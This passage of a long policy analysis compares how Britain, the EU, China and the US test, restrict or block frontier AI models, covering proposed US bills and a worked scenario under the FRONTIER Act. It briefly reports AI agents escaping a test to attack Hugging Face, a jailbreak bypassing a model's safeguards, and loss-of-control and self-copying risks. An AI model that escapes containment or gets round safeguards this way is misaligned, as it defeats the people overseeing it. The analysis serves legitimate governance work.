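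A cross-party committee of MPs wants much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in British policy. The government has no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It also hasn't defined how much risk is acceptable, so even a minister with the power to stop a model would have no agreed point at which to use it. Developers' own thresholds are a poor substitute. Mengesha and colleagues note that these differ substantially between companies and that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

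The best argument for leaving UK AISI as it is is that companies might show less to a body that could block a launch. They show it unreleased models now partly because it helps them and can't punish them. Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. With a legal right of access, the institute would not have to depend on companies' goodwill, but most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. Britain could fine their local offices or keep their products out of the country, though it could not easily make them hand over a model in California.

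### What the British government has proposed

Ministers have changed their position several times. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a bill that would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence, Tech Monitor reported. By October 2025 the government said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The health regulator would oversee a hospital's AI tool, for example. This works less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows in advance where people will use it.

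The summer's incidents reopened the question. In August, Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing if it would help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A month later, the government declined to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban work on superintelligent AI, but it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

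Those measures are now part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy, health and water. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on October 12 that the government would consider using the bill to address loss of control and the reporting of near-misses. The government proposed an amendment a week later.

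Accounts of the amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make them run tests, and penalise them if they refuse. The two descriptions are compatible, since a government that wants to understand incidents needs some way to make companies answer questions.

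Smith reads the law as covering a developer when an essential service depends on its model. If an energy company built a control system on an open-weight Chinese model, both the model and its developer could count as critical suppliers. This covers some of the most damaging failures, but it would do little about a model that a criminal abroad uses to attack a British utility if no British utility uses that model itself.

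*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the same bill had proposed a stronger measure, a last-resort power for ministers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems that run in them, in an emergency. Britain could enforce such an order because the data centre would be in Britain, even if the developer wasn't. But the order wouldn't reach a model that serves British users from a data centre in Virginia.

By mid-November, none of this had given British officials a power they could use over frontier models, and the MPs' committee still listed the power to halt deployment as missing. The government's own amendment depends on later regulations, which ministers will write after consulting industry. Until then, they can only make requests, as Narayan did in October when telling developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

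### The European Union: a legal category and a set of orders

The EU's AI Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Their developers have to address dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

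A model enters the class as follows:

1. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, regulators presume that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that a planned model will cross it.
2. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.
3. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

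The third route matters because a capable model, such as DeepSeek's R1, can fall below the line.

Developers in this class must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Many follow a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on sale. The Commission therefore starts from the developer's own assessment, without the weeks of hands-on testing before launch that UK AISI has had.

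If the report looks inadequate, officials can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 they can require the developer to fix a breach or reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act's term for these measures is "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

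European Union officials can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The American letter to Anthropic in June contained no technical findings. The European procedure protects companies better against a mistaken alarm, but it is much slower, so it would work poorly if a foreign intelligence service really were using a jailbreak and officials had to act immediately.

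The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, which would postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring to as late as December 2027, caused some confusion about these dates. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

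Four months into enforcement, the Commission is not publicly known to have restricted or recalled a model. Limited staffing may be one reason. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission was hiring in August, but it competes with other employers for a small pool of candidates.

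The Act also leaves national security to the 27 member states, and it does not apply to AI systems that are only for military, defence or national security use. This limits the evidence available to the Commission more than it limits the dangers the Act covers. A model that helps make a pathogen is still a systemic risk under the Act, even if it also threatens national security. But if French intelligence learned that a hostile group was using a particular model, France would decide whether to tell the Commission, and could act under its own law without doing so. The AI Office has no intelligence service to ask, whereas UK AISI has the NCSC.

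### China: control of services, guidance on models

China's rules apply mainly to services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers these services to the public in China. They exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. An internal model can therefore be highly capable without triggering the check, a gap that also worries American and British testers.

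In China, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register before launch. In *Red Lines*, a critical study from the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) describes a central registry of all public-facing AI products, run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, and writes that the rules give officials access to training data and model parameters. The measures themselves require companies to explain their data and algorithms and to provide "necessary" technical assistance, which is vague enough to include model parameters. By the end of March 2025 the administration had registered 346 services.

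A 2024 technical document, later turned into a national standard, describes the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct or people's personal rights.

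A model could thus pass while answering 25 of 500 forbidden questions. That many failures may be tolerable for rude remarks about officials, but 25 correct answers about nerve agents would be dangerous. The 2024 document mentions biological weapons, malicious software and self-copying AI as matters for attention but sets no pass mark for them.

If a registered service breaks the rules, Chinese officials can order corrections and suspend it. They can also have foreign services blocked. No American agency clearly has such strong powers over a hosted chatbot. The Chinese state can also use these powers for purposes unrelated to safety.

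Loss of control is covered in the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance without penalties that a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. The first version warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 added the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles. Remler emphasises other risks the framework lists, including "challenges to existing social order", and concludes that the whole system is an instrument of political control. He is right about the compulsory rules. But the framework's warnings about loss of control closely resemble those of Western scientists, and the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear AI it can't control, because it tolerates no rival centre of power.

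China's treatment of open weights is harder to reconcile with those fears. The revised framework acknowledges that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can retrain one for harmful purposes. Yet around the Lunar New Year in 2026, Chinese companies released a series of powerful open-weight models. Whoever runs a public service in China must register it, but that does little to protect someone in Brazil from an attacker who has downloaded the weights. Remler thinks Beijing tolerates these releases because widespread use of Chinese models extends the party's influence. A commercial explanation also fits, since free weights win users for companies that struggle to sell hosted services to wary foreign customers.

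### When the danger is in another country's model

Most governments have no frontier developer of their own, so the models that worry them are foreign, but they can try to get early access. ITPro reported in August that Narayan had told Reuters only Britain and the United States had it. Britain's access appears to have come into doubt in the autumn. Narayan's October 12 statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), described weeks of talks with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at a meeting of developers hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

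He announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The statement doesn't include the terms of access or whether the institute had Argon before the public did. It therefore doesn't resolve Conner's worry that the unpublished American review framework might limit sharing with foreign governments. The American government could also cut off British testers by accident. They are foreign nationals, so an export order worded like the one in June would require a licence before they could access the model.

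Another risk is losing access to a model as a customer. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so other rules or ordinary commercial choices must explain its 7%. Stricter laws may reduce Europeans' access somewhat, but the gap between the two figures is only four percentage points, which doesn't suggest a large effect so far.

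A government can also keep a foreign model out of its own important systems. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August British ministers floated a ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers. The ban could presumably cover an AI company, though it was not aimed at AI. Such a ban protects a power station from a backdoor in its own software, but not from a hacker elsewhere who uses the banned model.

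Better defences are the only measure against that which is fully under a government's own control. Two British pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, and Narayan has extended the work. This also creates an awkward dependence, since the models used for the repairs are presumably mostly American.

Every government can at least run its own tests on open-weight models, but doing so quickly is difficult. Remler found that, as of June 2026, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after release. He proposes a 72-hour limit for these assessments, along with monthly meetings among allies, whose cooperation he calls "limited and ad hoc". The British and American institutes came closer to that limit in July, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi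 K3 within a week of its launch. Three days is enough to run a standard set of hacking tests but probably not to search for a hidden backdoor, so a second report would need to follow once the slower tests are done.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese testers can't expect early access to each other's models, so the two governments have to rely on diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

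The channel could be valuable in a case like the Hugging Face attack. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital network. American officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing that a company had lost control of its agents could prevent retaliation, if the Americans believed it. They would want logs or other evidence, and Beijing would hesitate to share details of its best models with a rival. Both governments would also first have to learn of the incident, and the United States is still designing its system for companies to report such incidents.

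Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The two phrases are compatible, but they don't commit either country to anything the other could check.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that promise in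 its published account of the meeting, so later officials can cite its wording.

Britain hopes for a broader written agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Narayan says AI will be a central focus. The MPs' committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety. Britain is also exploring whether its hardware industry can help countries verify claims about how others develop and run AI. Without a way to check such claims, governments that signed a convention would have to trust what the others said about their models.

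## Should a law create a body that can block a model?

European officials can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. No law gives American officials that power, so in June 2026 they used an emergency letter under export rules. Martijn Rasser argues that they lacked a suitable alternative, because the United States has no standard process for checking a security claim about a model and no remedies that fit the size of the problem. When a concern comes up, officials can do nothing, apply pressure privately, or use emergency controls.

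His argument does not depend on whether the June order was justified. Even if the jailbreak had made Fable 5 unusually dangerous, someone still had to check Amazon's claim and choose a proportionate response. LawAI, a legal research group, drew a similar lesson within days of the shutdown. Rasser wants Congress to provide:

- an AI security review agency with its own legal basis and enough money to do the work;
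- emergency powers written for AI, with remedies in proportion to the problem;
- safeguards against capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees;
- the same process for every developer;
- a path for the United States and its allies to accept each other's reviews.

Graded remedies would probably make the most difference. For a narrow jailbreak, the agency might give the developer a week to repair its filters. For a more serious flaw, the agency could limit the model to vetted customers, and suspend it only if that failed. Accepting reviews by allied governments could save a developer from repeating the same tests in Britain and the United States, though the two governments would first have to agree on which tests to require.

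### What Congress is considering

The idea predates the Fable dispute. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have placed that office in the Commerce Department. The next year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

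As of December 4, 2026, three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without his formal support. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, who published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

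The table also includes *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November policy paper that proposes federal hazard levels. The FRONTIER details come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The MONITOR and SAFE columns follow Hashim and colleagues' comparison, which does not discuss appeals.

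| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Hazard-level framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned release of an advanced model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Planned internal use or release of a frontier model | The model's hazard level |
| Who decides? | New Commerce regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary | Commerce secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | Several agencies set the levels; federal examiners check the safeguards |
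| Power to block | No release without approval | Can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Can block release and issue emergency halts | None stated |
| Deadline | Not given | Provisional order lapses after 45 days; final order after 90, but renewable | Emergency orders available almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months | Hazard levels due within six months |
| Appeal | Not given | Expedited hearing, then federal court | Not given | None stated |
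| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive in the revised bill; July text barred some new state duties | Stronger state laws survive | Not addressed |

The bills differ most in how they treat a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. MONITOR keeps it off the market until officials approve it, while FRONTIER lets it go on sale unless the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk. MONITOR would catch more dangers but also delay more harmless models.

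FRONTIER's threshold for intervention is high. The harm must come from a single incident, so a model likely to cause ten separate attacks costing $500 million each would fall below it. But companies would have to report much smaller warning signs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July bill, notes that three of the bill's four types of reportable incident require no actual harm. Officials could therefore learn about a problem long before they had the power to act on it.

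SAFE would regulate companies' internal work more than the other proposals would. It would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders.

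Other bills are narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). It would complement any of the broader bills, because a developer can't obey an order to stop a model unless it is able to stop it.

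Federal proposals have quickly changed how they treat state law. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An early draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to set a federal minimum and let states go further. By December, all three main proposals had moved toward that approach. Under it, companies may have to satisfy several regulators, but states would still have their own rules if the federal body turned out to be weak.

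None of this is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. Earlier in 2026, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The administration has since accepted more oversight but has not endorsed a regulator with power to block models.

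### Nuclear plants, germ laboratories and banks

The November framework borrows its hazard levels from two older systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread. Each category has its own required safeguards. Biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps set, work similarly. Students can handle harmless microbes on an open bench at level one, while staff working with the deadliest viruses at level four must wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets.

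A similar scale for AI would give companies and officials a shared standard for how much protection is enough. Currently, each developer sets its own thresholds. The framework would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check the levels against real incidents.

The nuclear comparison fails first because models, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Every copy has the same abilities, and nobody can count the copies once a developer has published the model's weights. Inspectors can also measure plutonium by weighing it, but models have no obvious equivalent measure. Training compute is the closest, but developers need less of it each year to make a dangerous model.

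Biosafety levels deal better with copying, because pathogens multiply too. Laboratories that use them also decide on containment before the work starts, which is a useful practice. But a laboratory tries to keep the organism inside, whereas an AI company makes money by giving millions of people access, so the comparison fits a model that a company uses internally much better than one it sells to the public. A developer can also change a model's hazard level within weeks by retraining it or giving it new tools, while a stored virus stays much the same from year to year.

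Bank examination is a better precedent for overseeing a product that keeps changing. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks all year and review how they manage risk. The framework would put similar teams in the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models. Schiff has also supported independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). An examiner who saw a model during training could raise a problem months before launch.

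Bank examiners can check a bank's capital against a legal minimum, but AI examiners would have no comparable number. Having examiners on site doesn't guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 even though its supervisors had found serious weaknesses in how it managed risk. When a bank fails, regulators can take it over and protect its depositors, but taking over an AI company would do nothing about model weights that other people had already downloaded. American examiners also could not be stationed in a laboratory in Beijing.

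### Objections to a blocking power

Large companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would have let the government block a model only for an imminent risk above FRONTIER's casualty and damage thresholds, and let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

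Rasser replies that the system is already open to capture, because one company's unchecked claim can decide what happens to another's product. He is right that companies can influence the decision even without an agency, but that doesn't show that an agency would resist them. To reduce this risk, FRONTIER's July text would require independent verifiers to be licensed and to disclose their funding, and Congress's audit office to report each year on their independence. Its heaviest duties would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up would not have to pay to comply with them.

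SAFE's government evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, but they might still hope to work for the developer later. A waiting period before they could take such a job would be a sensible addition.

A president could also use a blocking power against a company he dislikes. FRONTIER gives the power to the commerce secretary, who also signed the June letter. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the secretary would appoint the new under secretary for AI security without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need. The paper says this exception is probably a drafting quirk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice.

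But the secretary has already restricted a model with much less process than the bill requires. Under FRONTIER he would have to give written reasons, justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and send it to Congress. Those duties would make a poorly justified order harder to defend, though they might not stop a determined official for the first few weeks. A board might be harder to pressure than one appointee. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) has published a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but the board's independence would depend on who sat on it.

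Opponents of regulation worry more about delay. Industry critics of the June draft objected to its audits and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, a 30-day review before each release cuts its lead in the market by a sixth. The delays don't accumulate, because the company can train its next model while officials review the last one. But customers, including people who defend networks, get each model a month later.

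A fixed deadline would limit the delay, but officials would then need a rule for reviews that miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that required CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if it ran out of time. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to finish testing. If a missed deadline blocked the model, an understaffed agency could delay releases across the industry. A reasonable compromise would be to allow release by default, with one short extension if testers have found a specific concern.

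Either way, the reviewer needs people who understand the models. If SAFE put ten evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, they would cost $21 million a year, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. That is more than CAISI's entire budget for 2026. Congress could easily afford it, but finding 60 suitable people would be harder. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers, who could pay higher salaries but would recruit from the same small pool.

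This is a good reason to build up the agency before giving it a large workload, but a weaker reason to give it no powers, because officials intervene without that expertise anyway. An emergency power that officials expect to use once or twice a year also needs far fewer staff than licensing every release.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a licensing system than for an emergency power. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That approach is based on the unpublished review framework. If the criteria for a licence were secret, companies would have a right to apply but wouldn't know how to qualify.

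FRONTIER deals with this better, at least for its regular assessments. The largest developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days, and explain what kinds of material they had removed. Officials could challenge excessive redactions. But the bill exempts the reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists and researchers could not use such requests to obtain the redacted material. Some evidence for an emergency order would also be classified. A judge can read it in private, but the company would struggle to respond to it without seeing it.

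Any law will also become outdated. FRONTIER was only a month old when Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). SAFE's 18-month wait is long for a fast-moving field, and even simple definitions can take longer. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting "critical" cyber incidents, officials still had not settled what a reportable incident was.

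The usual answer is to put broad duties in the law and let an agency update the details. FRONTIER mostly does this, with a yearly review of its requirements for company safety frameworks. But the July text lets the under secretary raise but not lower the 10²⁶ compute threshold, even though more efficient training will let equally capable models fall below it. Warner's bill avoids this problem by defining a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks. Congress could also keep the compute threshold and let officials add equally capable models that fall below it, as the European Commission already can.

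### June 2026 under the FRONTIER Act

FRONTIER's July text is detailed enough to test on a real case. Suppose that it had been fully in force when Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and that Fable 5 was large enough to count as a frontier model.

1. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive could still have phoned the Treasury secretary. Anthropic would already have had an independent verifier with access to its records. If the verifier had judged the flaw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to tell Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He would not have had to wait for it.
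2. On Friday, Lutnick could have made a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed such a risk. He would have had to consult the under secretary, but would not have needed a technical assessment.
3. He would have had to tell Anthropic about the problem and give it a chance to respond and repair the flaw. He could have skipped this step only by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent.
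4. His provisional order would have had to describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the restriction, and name any repair that would be enough.
5. Anthropic could have asked for an expedited hearing, at which Lutnick would have had to justify the order. It could also have gone to the federal district court in Washington.
6. The provisional order would have lapsed after 45 days at the latest. To replace it with a final order, Lutnick would have needed a full written finding.

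Anthropic would therefore have learned the government's reasons that evening, and officials would have had to commit to them in writing. Congress would also have received the order, instead of having to ask for the basis of the decision.

The restriction could have been much narrower. FRONTIER lets the secretary limit particular users, uses or safeguards, so Lutnick could have blocked requests to repair vulnerable code until Anthropic had a better filter. Anthropic would not have had to check anyone's nationality, and most customers could have kept using Fable 5. But the clause on scope also lets him suspend a whole model, and it does not require him to prefer a narrower order.

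At a hearing, Anthropic would have relied on its tests showing that other models found the same flaws. The bill's wording would have made this argument harder than it should be. Help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", which supports Anthropic's argument because other companies already offered similar models. But a separate exemption for public information covers only information available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The sponsors should state whether help from a rival's chatbot counts as publicly available.

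Anthropic would still have had a good case, because officials would have struggled to show from the public evidence that this jailbreak created an imminent risk of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Classified evidence that a Chinese group was using the jailbreak to prepare an attack might have been enough.

MONITOR or SAFE would have changed more before the launch. Officials would have had to assess Fable 5 before June 9, and a MONITOR licence would have settled whether the government had approved the release. Either review might still have missed Amazon's technique, since thousands of hours of testing had not found it.

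Much of what happened that Friday could also have happened under FRONTIER. The same secretary would have made the decision, and he could have acted within hours on a preliminary judgement. Mythos 5 would probably have gone offline too, because an order covers modified versions of a model unless it exempts them. The actual restriction lasted 18 days, well within the 45 that the bill allows, and under the bill it might have ended before any court ruled.

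Lutnick might also have avoided the new procedure. FRONTIER would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but his letter gave a different reason, that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models. Unless Congress also limits the use of export law, a future secretary could cite that reason again and restrict a model without a hearing.
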